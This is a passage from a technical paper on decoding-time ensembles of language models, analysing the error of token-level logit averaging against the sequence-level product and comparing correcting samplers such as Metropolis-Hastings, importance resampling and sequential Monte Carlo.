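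For exact specialists, $-\beta\log H(hv)$ is the value lost by using one continuation for all the rewards. The condition for exactness is that this loss is the same for every next token, whatever its size. Hunt and colleagues describe the uncorrected combination as approximately right when the policies diverge little along their trajectories. Low divergence is sufficient, but even a large correction would leave the policy unchanged if it had the same value for every action.

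None of this applies to averaging probabilities, another member of the family of ensembles that Chan and colleagues study. The step normalizers then all equal one, but averaging token by token still differs from averaging the probabilities of whole responses. To match the average over whole responses, a decoder has to shift weight toward whichever model gave the prefix a higher probability. This is easy because the decoder has already generated the prefix, whereas matching a product of models over whole responses requires information about continuations it has not generated yet.

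### Agreement on average is neither necessary nor sufficient

In the two-token example of the previous section, the models agree after a and disagree after b with $z=0.6$. The accumulated disagreement $-\log\rho$ is zero for half of the samples from $q$ and 0.51 nats for the other half, so it averages 0.26 nats. If the models also disagree after a, again with $z=0.6$, the average doubles to 0.51 nats. The combination is nevertheless exact, because $\rho$ is now the same for every response.

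In long responses, a small average disagreement per token can instead produce a large error. Suppose both models choose a or b with equal probability and then write 1,000 more tokens. After a, they agree completely. After b, one model gives the two possible tokens probabilities of about 57% and 43% at each position, and the other reverses them, so $z=0.99$ at each step. Averaged over samples from $q$, the disagreement is only about 0.005 nats per token. But the continuation factor after b is $0.99^{1000}\approx4.3\times10^{-5}$, so $p$ starts with b about four times in 100,000, while $q$ does so half the time.

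The error comes from the variation in $\log\rho$ between responses. Averaging the disagreement over tokens does not show how much of it is common to all responses or how much accumulates on one branch.

### The size of the error

Dividing $q$ by $p$ gives $Z/\rho(y)$, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{Z}{\rho(y)}\right]=\log\mathbb{E}_q[\rho]-\mathbb{E}_q[\log\rho].$$

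The logarithm is concave, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero only when $\rho$ is constant. The term $-\mathbb{E}_q[\log\rho]$ is the weighted sum of KL divergences from $q$ to the models, and $-\log Z$ is the smallest value any distribution can achieve for this sum. In the two-token example, the sum is 0.255 nats for $q$ and the minimum is 0.223 nats, so the error of the token-level product is 0.032 nats.

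A decoder records $\log\rho$ for every sample, so it can estimate both terms of the divergence from $M$ samples, taking the log of their average $\rho$ and subtracting their average $\log\rho$. This estimate tends to be too low. Kurennoy and colleagues show that its expected value never exceeds the true divergence and rises toward it as $M$ grows. Responses with a high $\rho$ may be rare under $q$, and a small sample will usually miss them.

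When $\log\rho$ varies little, expanding the first term gives a simpler formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_q(\log\rho).$$

The next term of the expansion is one sixth of the third central moment of $\log\rho$, which measures how lopsided its distribution is.

This formula explains why closely related models combine so well. Kurennoy and colleagues start from a common model $\pi_0$, multiply its next-token probabilities by $e^{\delta a_i(v,h)}$ to obtain the $i$th model, and renormalize. The number $\delta$ sets how far apart the models are. A step normalizer reaches its maximum of one when the models coincide, so a small separation lowers it only to second order:

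$$-\log z(h)\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2}\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Var}_{v\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid h)}\big[a_i(v,h)-\bar a(v,h)\big],$$

where $\bar a$ is the weighted average of the $a_i$. Let $D(y)$ be the total of these weighted variances along a response. Then $\log\rho\approx-\delta^2D/2$, and inserting this into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\frac{\delta^4}{8}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(D)+O(|\delta|^5).$$

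Halving the separation between the models therefore divides the error by about sixteen. If $D$ is the same for all responses, the fourth-order term vanishes, although smaller errors can remain. The two-token example belongs to this family with $\delta=\ln3$, which is not especially small, so the fourth-order formula gives 0.046 nats instead of the true 0.032.

The theorem holds for a fixed set of possible responses as $\delta$ shrinks. Kurennoy and colleagues warn that its remainder is not uniform in the length of the response, so the theorem does not justify treating the error as small for long responses from models a fixed distance apart.

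A cruder bound needs no approximation. Suppose every step normalizer is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and responses have at most $T$ tokens. Then $\log\rho$ lies between $-T\varepsilon$ and zero. Since $\log Z\le0$, the divergence is at most $T\varepsilon$. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, adds a second limit of $(T\varepsilon)^2/8$, which is tighter while $T\varepsilon$ is below 8. Together,

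$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\le\min\left(T\varepsilon,\ \frac{(T\varepsilon)^2}{8}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and 500 tokens, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.03 nats. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ the limit is 3.1 nats, which is too loose to guarantee much. In real decoding, the models will also disagree by far more than 0.01 nats at some prefixes, so the bound is mainly useful for showing how the error can scale.

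### Growth with length

The log of the accumulated normalizer is a sum over steps, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log\rho)=\sum_t\mathrm{Var}(\log z_t)+2\sum_{s<t}\mathrm{Cov}(\log z_s,\log z_t).$$

The first sum has about $T$ terms and the second about $T^2/2$. If disagreement at one step reveals little about disagreement much later, most of the covariances are negligible and the variance grows linearly with length. If an early choice determines how much the models disagree for the rest of the response, the covariances all have similar sizes and the variance grows quadratically.

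Kurennoy and colleagues analyze the linear case by concatenating independent copies of a two-token problem, so that the divergences of the copies add. The divergence in the two-token example is 0.0323 nats, so a 100-token response made of 50 copies has an error of $50\times0.0323\approx1.6$ nats.

They also computed exact divergences for small random problems with three models and a vocabulary of four tokens. They drew each model's next-token probabilities independently at every prefix, so an early token carries little information about later disagreement. The average error was 0.042 nats for responses of 3 tokens, 0.154 for 6 and 0.270 for 10. The first step adds no error because its normalizer is the same for all responses. The average error per remaining step was 0.021, 0.031 and 0.030 nats, so total error grew close to linearly between 6 and 10 tokens. The error depended more on how concentrated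 the models' probabilities were than on response length. At 6 tokens, it averaged 0.034 nats for models with fairly even probabilities and 0.603 for models that concentrated on a few tokens. Errors on individual problems varied widely around these averages.

For the quadratic case, extend the two-token example so that $n$ tokens follow the first one. After a the models agree on all of them. After b they give 0.9 to opposite tokens at every position. The continuation factor after b is then $0.6^n$, and

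$$p(\text{b})=\frac{0.6^n}{1+0.6^n},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\log\cosh\frac{x}{2},\qquad x=n\log\frac{1}{0.6}\approx0.51\,n.$$

| Disagreeing tokens after b | $q(\text{b})$ | $p(\text{b})$ | KL in nats | Half the variance of $\log\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 1.87 | 3.26 |
| 50 | 0.5 | $8\times10^{-12}$ | 12.1 | 81.5 |

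Under the sequence-level mixture, b all but disappears after ten tokens of disagreement, while the token-level product still picks it half the time.

For small $x$ the divergence is about $x^2/8$, which is half the variance. For large $x$ it approaches $x/2-\log2$, so the growth slows from quadratic to linear. It has to slow eventually because the bound $T\varepsilon$ is linear in length. The variance formula remains quadratic, so it overstates the error by a factor of 1.7 at ten tokens and almost 7 at fifty.

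The formula can be accurate even when the variance is large. For the 50 independent copies it gives 1.63 nats, and the true value is 1.61. A sum of many independent terms is roughly normally distributed, and the formula is exact for a normal distribution, whatever its variance. In the branching example, however, $\log\rho$ takes only two widely separated values. Anyone estimating the error from recorded normalizers should therefore plot the distribution of $\log\rho$ before relying on its variance.

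The two patterns can produce very different errors from the same amount of disagreement. The 50 independent copies and the single branch with 50 disagreeing tokens both have an average accumulated disagreement of 12.8 nats under $q$, but the error is 1.6 nats for the copies and 12.1 nats for the single branch.

Kurennoy and colleagues use a more general branching example, in which the models may disagree after both first tokens. The formula stays the same, with $x$ equal to the difference in disagreement per token between the branches times the number of remaining tokens. Token-by-token combination could therefore have a smaller error for two models that disagree strongly after both first tokens than for two that disagree mildly after one and not at all after the other.

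Real specialists probably show both patterns. Differences in wording come and go throughout a response. But the opening of an answer to a risky question may determine whether the rest refuses or complies, and the predictions of a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist could differ far more after one of these openings than after the other. Such early commitments would produce the largest errors.

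Errors like the one in the branching example may also be the easiest to repair by reweighting samples from $q$. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples this requires grows exponentially with the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. In the branching example, this divergence never exceeds $\log2$, since half of the samples from $q$ start with a and are what $p$ requires. For the independent copies, it grows by about 0.032 nats per copy. With 1,000 copies, the required number of samples is on the order of $e^{32}$, or tens of trillions, because almost no response from $q$ contains enough of the right choices.

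### The cost in the alignment objective

For exact specialists with the same reference and $\beta$, the identity for the objective $J$ translates the divergence directly into a loss:

$$J(p)-J(q)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The branching example with ten disagreeing tokens has a loss of $1.87\beta$. If the reference gives every available token the same probability, $q$ is again identical to the reference. It then has no KL penalty, but its expected combined reward is $2.52\beta$ lower than that of $p$. The mixture $p$ has a KL penalty of $0.66\beta$, which leaves it with an advantage of $1.87\beta$. In other problems $p$ may have a lower expected reward than $q$ and make up for it with a smaller penalty, because the formula guarantees only a better value of $J$.

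Increasing $\beta$ gives each nat of divergence more weight in the loss, but it also brings the specialists closer to the reference and to one another. For fixed rewards, $1/\beta$ plays the role of the separation $\delta$ when $\beta$ is large. The divergence then falls as $1/\beta^4$ and the loss as $1/\beta^3$, so doubling an already large $\beta$ divides the loss by about eight. Averaging logits is therefore most reliable for specialists that a strong penalty has kept close to their reference. There is also less to gain from combining these specialists, because they behave most like the reference.

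For models that were not trained on rewards, Kurennoy and colleagues use a consensus objective, the negative weighted sum of KL divergences to the models. The same formula then holds with $\beta$ replaced by one, without requiring the models to be optimal for any objective.

With imperfect specialists, the product of the trained models, $p$, can favor a different first token from the true optimum. Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case in which the exact specialists disagree only after one first token and the trained specialists disagree only after the other. With five disagreeing tokens and the probabilities used above, the true optimum starts with b 93% of the time, whereas $p$ does so 7% of the time. The token-level product does not account for later disagreement when choosing the first token, so it starts with b 50% of the time in both cases. Exact sampling from $p$ would therefore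 diverge from the true optimum by 2.19 nats, more than three times the 0.66 nats from averaging the logits.

The trained specialists in this example are each about 2.2 nats from their own optima, so their errors are severe, and they occur where they do the most harm. Still, the example shows that moving from $q$ to $p$ does not always improve the reward objective. The normalizers measure disagreement between the supplied models, whether it comes from conflicting rewards or poor training.

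### Why the sequence-level mixture prefers shorter responses

Each step where the models disagree multiplies $\rho$ by a number below one. A longer response has more such steps, so $p$ gives it less probability than $q$ does, other things being equal.

To isolate this effect, suppose two models write one sentence at a time. Before each sentence, including the first, both stop with a probability of 0.1. Otherwise they make a single choice about the next sentence, on which they disagree with $z=0.6$. Each model writes nine sentences on average. So does $q$, because the models agree on when to stop. For $p$, the continuation factor at each decision to stop or go on satisfies

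$$H=0.1+0.9\times0.6\,H,$$

which gives $H\approx0.217$. The probability of stopping is $0.1/H=0.46$, and the average falls to 1.2 sentences. Even with mild disagreement, at $z=0.95$, it is only 5.9. Neither model prefers short responses. They are more probable under $p$ because they contain fewer choices for the models to disagree about.

The token-level product can also shorten responses, but for a different reason. If the end token competes with the tokens the models disagree about, multiplying the probabilities favors the end token, since both models support it. If this example combined the decision to stop and the choice of content in one step, the average under $q$ would fall from nine to 5.4, while the average under $p$ would remain 1.2.

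A disagreement between the models that is too small to notice at any single token could noticeably change how long the answers are. If the models disagree by a constant $d$ nats per token, then $\log\rho$ is $-d$ times the length, and the divergence is about $d^2/2$ times the variance of the length. For example, if $d=0.01$ and lengths under $q$ are roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the divergence is 0.5 nats, and responses from $p$ are on average 100 tokens shorter than those from $q$.

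Experiments with language models are consistent with this direction. Kurennoy and colleagues combined a specialist in accuracy with one in brevity on grade-school mathematics problems. Responses had averaged 260 to 330 tokens, and a correction toward $p$ shortened them by 16 to 42 tokens. This effect is hard to attribute to length alone because one specialist favors brevity, so the two would be expected to disagree most in wordy passages.

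Whether the shortening is desirable depends on why the models disagree. For exact specialists, it is part of the optimum, because a continuation on which they conflict has a lower combined reward. But two models trained separately may also differ in ways unrelated to their objectives. These differences also lower $\rho$ at every token, so $p$ penalizes length for no good reason. Dividing $\log\rho$ by the number of tokens to offset this penalty would generally change the target, as Kurennoy and colleagues note, so the corrected samples would no longer come from $p$.

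### Negative weights and extrapolation

Some methods give one model a negative weight. Decoding-time realignment gives the reference a weight of $1-\lambda$, which is negative when $\lambda$ exceeds one and the method extrapolates beyond the aligned model $\pi^*$ to a weaker KL penalty. The step normalizer is then

$$z(h)=\sum_v\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid h)\left(\frac{\pi^*(v\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid h)}\right)^{\lambda}\ge1.$$

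The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality. The ratio in parentheses averages one under the reference, and raising it to a power above one is convex, so the average cannot fall below one. Equality requires the two models to agree.

The identity $p(y)=q(y)\rho(y)/Z$, the exactness condition and the formulas for the divergence hold for weights of either sign. But when a weight is negative, $\rho$ increases with disagreement between the aligned model and the reference. This reverses the bias, so the token-level product gives too little probability to responses on which the two models differ most.

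Suppose the reference model gives a and b equal probability as the first token, then gives each of two endings equal probability. The aligned model differs only after b, where it gives one ending probability 0.9. With $\lambda=2$, the normalizer after b is $0.9^2/0.5+0.1^2/0.5=1.64$. The sequence-level mixture therefore gives b probability $1.64/2.64\approx0.62$, while the token-level product gives it 0.5. The error is 0.030 nats, about the same as in the original example. With ten such tokens after b instead of one, the sequence-level $p(\text{b})$ would rise to 0.993.

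The soft values explain the reversal. For an exactly aligned model,

$$\log H(h)=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big(V_{\beta/\lambda}(h)-V_\beta(h)\big),$$

where the subscript is the penalty strength used to compute the soft value. A weaker penalty lets the policy concentrate on the best continuations, so $V_{\beta/\lambda}$ is at least as large as $V_\beta$. The gap is widest at prefixes that can lead to very good or very bad outcomes. The averaged logits still contain the values for the old penalty and so underrate these prefixes. In this setting the loss from sampling $q$ is $(\beta/\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, because the new objective has a penalty strength of $\beta/\lambda$.

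With more than two models, a negative weight does not determine the direction of the bias. Adding two rewards at full strength instead of averaging them means giving each specialist a weight of one and the reference a weight of minus one. The step normalizer $z$ is then one plus the covariance, under the reference, of the probability ratios $\pi_1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_2/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It exceeds one when the specialists favor the same tokens and falls below one when they favor opposite tokens. For example, if the reference gives two tokens probability 0.5 each, then $z=1.64$ when both specialists give 0.9 to the same token, and $z=0.36$ when they give 0.9 to opposite tokens. The token-level product would undervalue the first case and overvalue the second.

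Extrapolation can also reverse the effect on length. If the earlier models, which stop before each sentence with probability 0.1, have $z=1.05$ for the choice of the next sentence, the average length under $p$ rises from nine sentences to about 17. Once $z$ reaches $1/0.9\approx1.11$, the weighted products of ever longer responses no longer have a finite sum, and $p$ does not exist. Chan and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a finite $Z$ in their definition of an ensemble. Nonnegative weights that sum to one avoid the problem because they guarantee $Z\le1$. The sum is also finite if the aligned model is exactly optimal for a bounded reward. For other models, a length limit makes the sum finite, but much of the probability may then fall on responses close to the limit. The token-level product remains well defined even when $p$ does not exist, so running the decoder would not reveal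 the problem.

A negative weight puts the reference's probability in the denominator, so small errors in its estimates for rare tokens can dominate the result. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.001 under the reference and 0.1 under the aligned model, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions, the combined distribution with $\lambda=2$ gives this token about 92%. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) ranks tokens by the ratio between a model trained with direct preference optimization and the model from which that training started, which corresponds to weights of one and minus one. To avoid choosing implausible tokens with a high ratio, it first removes tokens whose probability under the trained model is too low. It then decodes greedily, so it samples from neither $q$ nor $p$. The filter protects against bad ratios at the current step, but it does not supply the missing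 continuation factor.

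## Samplers that correct the token-level product

A decoder that samples from the token-level product can compute each response's accumulated normalizer $\rho(y)$ with almost no extra computation by summing $\log z$ as it generates. Since $p$ is proportional to $q\rho$, $\rho(y)$ is enough to turn samples from $q$ into exact or approximate samples from $p$. The weights are again nonnegative and sum to one unless stated otherwise.

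### Rejection sampling

With such weights, $\rho(y)$ lies between zero and one, so it can serve as a probability. Rejection sampling draws a response from $q$, keeps it with probability $\rho(y)$, and otherwise starts again. The probability of drawing and keeping $y$ on a single try is $q(y)\rho(y)=Z\,p(y)$. The kept responses therefore follow $p$ exactly, and the average number of tries is $1/Z$.

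In the two-token example $Z=0.8$, so a sample from $p$ takes 1.25 tries on average. For 50 independent copies of that example, $Z$ is $0.8^{50}$ and the average rises to about 70,000 tries. The sampler can save some work by giving up early. It applies the same rule one factor at a time, continuing past each prefix with probability $z(h)$ and otherwise starting over. The average try then ends within about 10 of the 100 tokens, but one response still requires generating about 700,000 tokens.

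The number of responses rejection sampling discards depends on how much the models disagree, even where the disagreement causes no bias. Suppose two models disagree with $z=0.6$ at each of 50 positions, regardless of the preceding tokens. Then $\rho$ is the same for every response and $q$ already equals $p$, yet rejection sampling would discard more than 100 billion responses for each one it keeps. Dividing $\rho$ by its largest possible value would solve the problem here, but finding that value generally means searching all responses. With a negative weight on the reference, $\rho$ is at least one, so rejection sampling is impossible without an upper bound to divide it by.

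### Importance resampling

Importance resampling draws a fixed number $M$ of candidates from $q$ and returns candidate $j$ with probability $\rho(y_j)/\sum_k\rho(y_k)$. Any factor common to all $\rho$ values cancels, so uniform disagreement doesn't affect which candidate is chosen. The output distribution approaches $p$ as $M$ grows but is only approximate for finite $M$.

In the two-token example, the first token is *a* with probability 0.5 under $q$ and 0.625 under $p$. With two candidates drawn from $q$, both start with *a* a quarter of the time. Half the time only one does, and the sampler picks it with probability $1/(1+0.6)=0.625$. The output therefore starts with *a* with probability $0.25+0.5\times0.625\approx0.56$. This halves the gap, and the divergence from $p$ falls from 0.032 to 0.008 nats. With $M$ candidates, the gap is roughly proportional to $1/M$.

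### How many candidates are enough

The number of candidates needed to correct the bias depends on $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and not on $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$. This is because responses from $q$ that are unlikely under $p$ receive low weights and only waste some computation, whereas reweighting cannot supply responses that are likely under $p$ but that $q$ rarely produces. A typical response from $p$ is about $e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$ times more probable under $p$ than under $q$, so a sampler must draw roughly that many candidates before such responses appear as often as they should.

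Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, made this precise. Let $L=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ and $W=p/q$. If we estimate the average of a function $f$ under $p$ by weighting $M=e^{L+t}$ draws from $q$, the expected absolute error is at most

$$\|f\|\left(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr_{y\sim p}\big(\log W(y)>L+t/2\big)}\right),$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ under $p$. A matching result shows that $e^{L-t}$ draws are too few when $\log W$ stays close to its average $L$. They also cover the version in which $Z$ is unknown and the weights are divided by their sum, as in importance resampling. With too few draws, this version can be badly wrong without any visible sign. There is a set of low-weight responses to which the estimate almost always gives all the probability, even when their true share under $p$ is small.

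This is why correcting the large bias in the previous section's branching example takes only a few candidates. With 50 disagreeing tokens after *b*, $e^{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$ is about 180,000, but 99.9% of the time at least one of ten candidates starts with *a*.

The opposite case is harder to notice. Suppose both models start with token $a$ with probability one in a million, and otherwise with $b$. After $a$ they agree, and after $b$ they disagree on 27 tokens with $z=0.6$, which makes $\rho$ about one in a million. The two branches then have about equal probability under $p$. The bias $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is only about 0.7 nats, but finding a response that starts with $a$ takes about a million draws from $q$.

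This example also shows why the second term of the bound matters. $L$ is about 6.1 nats, which by itself would suggest a few hundred candidates. But $\log W$ is far above $L$ on one branch and far below it on the other, so the average describes neither branch. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) likewise points out that the theorem is more precise than its usual summary, the threshold $e^L$.

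A more familiar way to choose a sample size is to use the variance of the weights. This is safe but can require far more candidates than necessary, because a few rare, enormous weights dominate the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that $e^{\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}$ never exceeds one plus the chi-square divergence, which measures this variance, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. For 1,000 copies of the two-token example, the variance calculation gives about $10^{26}$ candidates instead of tens of trillions.

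Even the smaller number of candidates, $e^L$, is impractically large, and it still leaves a large error. Kurennoy and colleagues measure this error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. For many independent copies, $e^L$ candidates leave a distance of about one half. With 1,000 copies, reducing it to 16% would take roughly 2,500 times as many candidates. Their theorem holds for every rule that returns one of the candidates, including rules with complete knowledge of $p$ and $q$. A better selection rule therefore cannot remove the need for exponentially many candidates, and the sampler would have to draw better ones.

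### Metropolis-Hastings

Metropolis-Hastings uses the same candidates one after another. It starts with the first draw from $q$ as its current response. Each new draw then replaces the current response with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\rho(y_{\text{new}})}{\rho(y_{\text{old}})}\right).$$

The sampler always replaces the current response with a candidate that has a higher $\rho$, and sometimes with one that has a lower $\rho$. After the last candidate, it returns the current response. Gareev and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 to correct another kind of step-by-step normalization, and Kurennoy and colleagues apply it to products of models.

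The rule leaves $p$ unchanged because moves between any two responses balance. If the current response follows $p$, the probability of being at $y$ and moving to $y'$ is

$$p(y)\,q(y')\min\left(1,\frac{\rho(y')}{\rho(y)}\right)=\frac{q(y)\,q(y')}{Z}\min\big(\rho(y),\rho(y')\big).$$

The right-hand side is symmetric in $y$ and $y'$, so equal probability flows in each direction. The chain also converges to $p$ from any starting point, because each update is equivalent to drawing from $p$ with probability $\varepsilon=Z/\max_y\rho(y)$ and otherwise making a move that leaves $p$ unchanged. After $n$ updates, the total variation distance from $p$ is therefore at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ times its initial value.

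In the two-token example, $\varepsilon=0.8$ and each update reduces the error by exactly a factor of five. The probability of a is 0.5 with one candidate, 0.6 with two and 0.62 with three. Importance resampling needs about 24 candidates to come equally close to 0.625.

Proposals do not depend on the current response, so a server can generate all $M$ candidates in parallel and run the chain afterwards. Selection takes only a few arithmetic operations per candidate.

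### Why Metropolis-Hastings dominates importance resampling

The main theorem of Kurennoy and colleagues compares the two methods when both select from the same number of candidates. It measures distance with $f$-divergences,

$$D_f(\mu\,\|\,p)=\sum_y p(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)}{p(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. Different choices of $f$ give total variation, chi-square and the KL divergence in both directions. Let $\mu_M$ be the distribution of responses that Metropolis-Hastings returns with $M$ candidates, and $\nu_M$ the one for importance resampling. Then for every $M$ and every such $f$,

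$$D_f(\mu_M\,\|\,p)\le D_f(\nu_M\,\|\,p).$$

For total variation and both KL divergences, the inequality is strict whenever $M\ge2$ and $q\ne p$.

The theorem assumes that $q$ gives positive probability to only finitely many responses, that $\rho$ is positive, that the candidates are drawn independently from $q$, and that the chain starts from the first candidate. The number $M$ must not depend on which candidates are drawn. These assumptions are not specific to language models. They also do not require $\rho$ to be below one, so the theorem covers negative weights too if responses have a maximum length.

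"Dominates" refers to the distribution of the returned response, averaged over all possible sets of candidates. It does not mean that Metropolis-Hastings picks the better response from a given set or scores higher on a task, and the theorem compares it only with ordinary importance resampling. Other rules can do better on particular problems. Suppose $q$ chooses between two responses with equal probability and their $\rho$ values are 1/2 and 1. The target gives the second response probability 0.667. With two candidates, Metropolis-Hastings returns it with probability 0.625, but selecting in proportion to $\rho^2$ gives 0.65. However, Kurennoy and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the $\rho$ values and beats Metropolis-Hastings on one problem in total variation or KL divergence must do worse on another.

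The proof expresses both methods as selecting the candidate with the smallest ratio. Each candidate $j$ gets an independent random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1. The candidate with the smallest $U_j/\rho(y_j)$ has the same distribution as the output of Metropolis-Hastings. Replacing $U_j$ with $-\log(1-U_j)$ gives importance resampling. This replacement increases large values of $U_j$ by a larger factor than small ones, so a candidate that had the smallest ratio despite a large $U_j$, because of its high $\rho$, may no longer be selected. Whenever the two methods select different candidates, the one selected by Metropolis-Hastings therefore has the higher $\rho$.

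Favoring responses with a higher $\rho$ is an improvement only if the method does not give them too much probability. The second half of the proof shows that Metropolis-Hastings still gives high-$\rho$ responses less probability than $p$ does, and importance resampling gives them even less. Returning the candidate with the highest $\rho$ does overshoot, because more candidates would push it toward a single extreme response.

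Metropolis-Hastings has the greatest advantage over importance resampling when the models are close together. In the family of models from the previous section with separation $\delta$, the divergence with $M$ candidates falls as $\delta^4/M^2$ for importance resampling and as $\delta^{4M}$ for Metropolis-Hastings. With two candidates, halving the separation therefore divides the divergence by 16 for importance resampling and by 256 for Metropolis-Hastings. For long responses with widely varying $\rho$, the theory predicts no such advantage, because both methods reach the same limiting error, which no selection rule can beat.

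Kurennoy and colleagues also compared samplers on small random problems like those in the previous section. They used three settings: 6-token responses, 6-token responses with more concentrated next-token probabilities, and 10-token responses. Each sampler had a budget equivalent to nine complete responses.

| Method | 6 tokens | 6 tokens, concentrated | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level product (one response) | 0.238 | 0.516 | 0.302 |
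| Importance resampling | 0.030 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.043 |
| Metropolis-Hastings | 0.003 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Candidate with the highest $\rho$ | 0.472 | 0.215 | 0.412 |

The entries are estimated total variation distances from $p$, calculated after grouping responses with similar $\rho$. Metropolis-Hastings had a lower estimate than importance resampling on all 23 problems, and the lowest of all the tested samplers on 17. However, the responses were very short, which limits the advantage that methods working on partial responses could show.

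### Ways that a correction can go wrong

A stopping rule that depends on the candidates, such as stopping as soon as one looks good, can make the result worse than no correction. Kurennoy and colleagues give an example with two equally likely responses and $\rho$ values of 1/2 and 1, so that $p$ gives the first response probability 1/3. Suppose the sampler stops immediately if it draws the first response, and otherwise makes one Metropolis-Hastings update. It returns the first response 62.5% of the time, which is further from 1/3 than the 50% under $q$.

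Truncation is another source of error. Many decoders use top-k sampling, which samples only from the k most probable tokens. Truncating only the combined distribution prevents the decoder from proposing some responses that $p$ can produce, and no acceptance rule can restore them. A valid alternative is to restrict every model to the same tokens, renormalize each model, and then calculate $z$. The samples then come from the product of the restricted models, which is a different target.

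The chain converges from any starting point, so it can start from the greedy response instead of a random one. But the greedy response on its own is further from $p$ than a draw from $q$, and the dominance theorem doesn't apply to a chain that starts there.

The recorded normalizers can guarantee a minimum improvement from the correction. The previous section estimated $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ as the log of the average $\rho$ minus the average of $\log\rho$. For $M$ candidates, the expected value of this estimate is a lower bound on how much either selection method reduces the KL divergence from $p$. In the two-token example with two candidates, the bound is 0.016 nats, while Metropolis-Hastings reduces the divergence by 0.031 nats and importance resampling by 0.024. If the specialists are exact, multiplying the bound by $\beta$ gives a lower bound on the gain in the alignment objective.

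No comparable guarantee exists for the error that remains. Until the sampler sees a rare branch with a high $\rho$, its records look the same as if no such branch existed. Kurennoy and colleagues prove a limit on any certificate based only on sampled responses and their normalizers. For example, with $Z=0.01$, 17 candidates in the chain and 50 samples for checking it, a certificate that is valid 95% of the time must report a possible total variation error of at least 0.33 in at least 45% of cases, even when the actual error is zero. The acceptance rate does not reveal the error either, because a chain can move freely among responses that are all in the wrong region. In their runs on grade-school mathematics problems, the chains accepted between 41% and 54% of new candidates, which shows only that they were not stuck.

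### Sequential Monte Carlo

All the methods so far, apart from rejection sampling with early stopping, finish every response before judging it. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps $M$ partial responses, called particles, and starts to correct them during generation. In the version that Chan and colleagues use for ensembles of language models, each particle starts as an empty response. For a weighted product of models that share a tokenizer, every step works as follows:

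1. Extend each unfinished particle by one token from the token-level product.
2. Multiply its weight by the step normalizer $z(h)$ of the prefix it just extended.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new set of $M$ particles from the old ones with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give them all the same weight.

The third step copies promising particles and drops others. The test for uneven weights is the effective sample size, $(\sum_j W_j)^2/\sum_j W_j^2$, where $W_j$ is the weight of particle $j$. It equals $M$ when the weights are equal and approaches one when a single particle has almost all the weight. Finally, the sampler returns one particle with probability proportional to its weight. With only one particle, the method reduces to sampling from $q$. Without the resampling in step 3, each particle's final weight is $\rho(y)$ and the method is importance resampling.

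Chan and colleagues prove that the token-level product is the locally optimal way to extend a particle, meaning that it minimizes the variance of the weight update. It reduces this variance to zero, since $z(h)$ is the same whichever token the particle receives. The optimality is local because it covers only the next weight. The best choice for the whole response would include the continuation factor.

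The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of $Z$ for any number of particles. The weighted particles converge to $p$ as their number grows, but the output is biased for any finite number. The estimate $\hat Z$ also helps compare settings, because the average of $\log\hat Z$ is at most $\log Z$ minus the KL divergence of the sampler's output from $p$. Chan and colleagues found that this average improved little beyond about 10 to 25 particles. This suggests that the sampler's output was close to $p$, but it could also mean that the particles kept missing the same rare responses.

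Resampling helps most when disagreement accumulates gradually. In the example of many independent copies, the sampler can correct each copy soon after generating it, before the biases multiply. Under standard conditions, the number of particles then needs to grow only roughly linearly with response length, rather than exponentially.

The weights reflect only past disagreement, however, so resampling can drop the wrong particles. In the earlier three-token example, the disagreement comes at the second token in responses starting with a and at the third in those starting with b. Every complete response has $\rho=0.6$, and the token-level product is exact. But after the second token, a particle on a has weight 0.6 and one on b has weight 1. If the sampler uses two particles and resamples at that point, it returns a response starting with a only 46.7% of the time instead of 50%. Neither Metropolis-Hastings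 nor importance resampling would introduce this error.

Resampling may matter less than the weights. Chan and colleagues tested several resampling thresholds with ten particles, including a setting that never resamples. Expected accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points, which is within measurement uncertainty. Their ensembles took the minimum of the models' probabilities instead of the product, so this is indirect evidence for $p$.

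### Running times

Chan and colleagues measured the average time to generate a JSON document. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, combining each model with itself under two different prompts.

| Method | Llama (seconds) | Qwen (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Token-by-token ensemble | 1.93 | 2.19 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, 25 particles | 8.62 | 9.14 |
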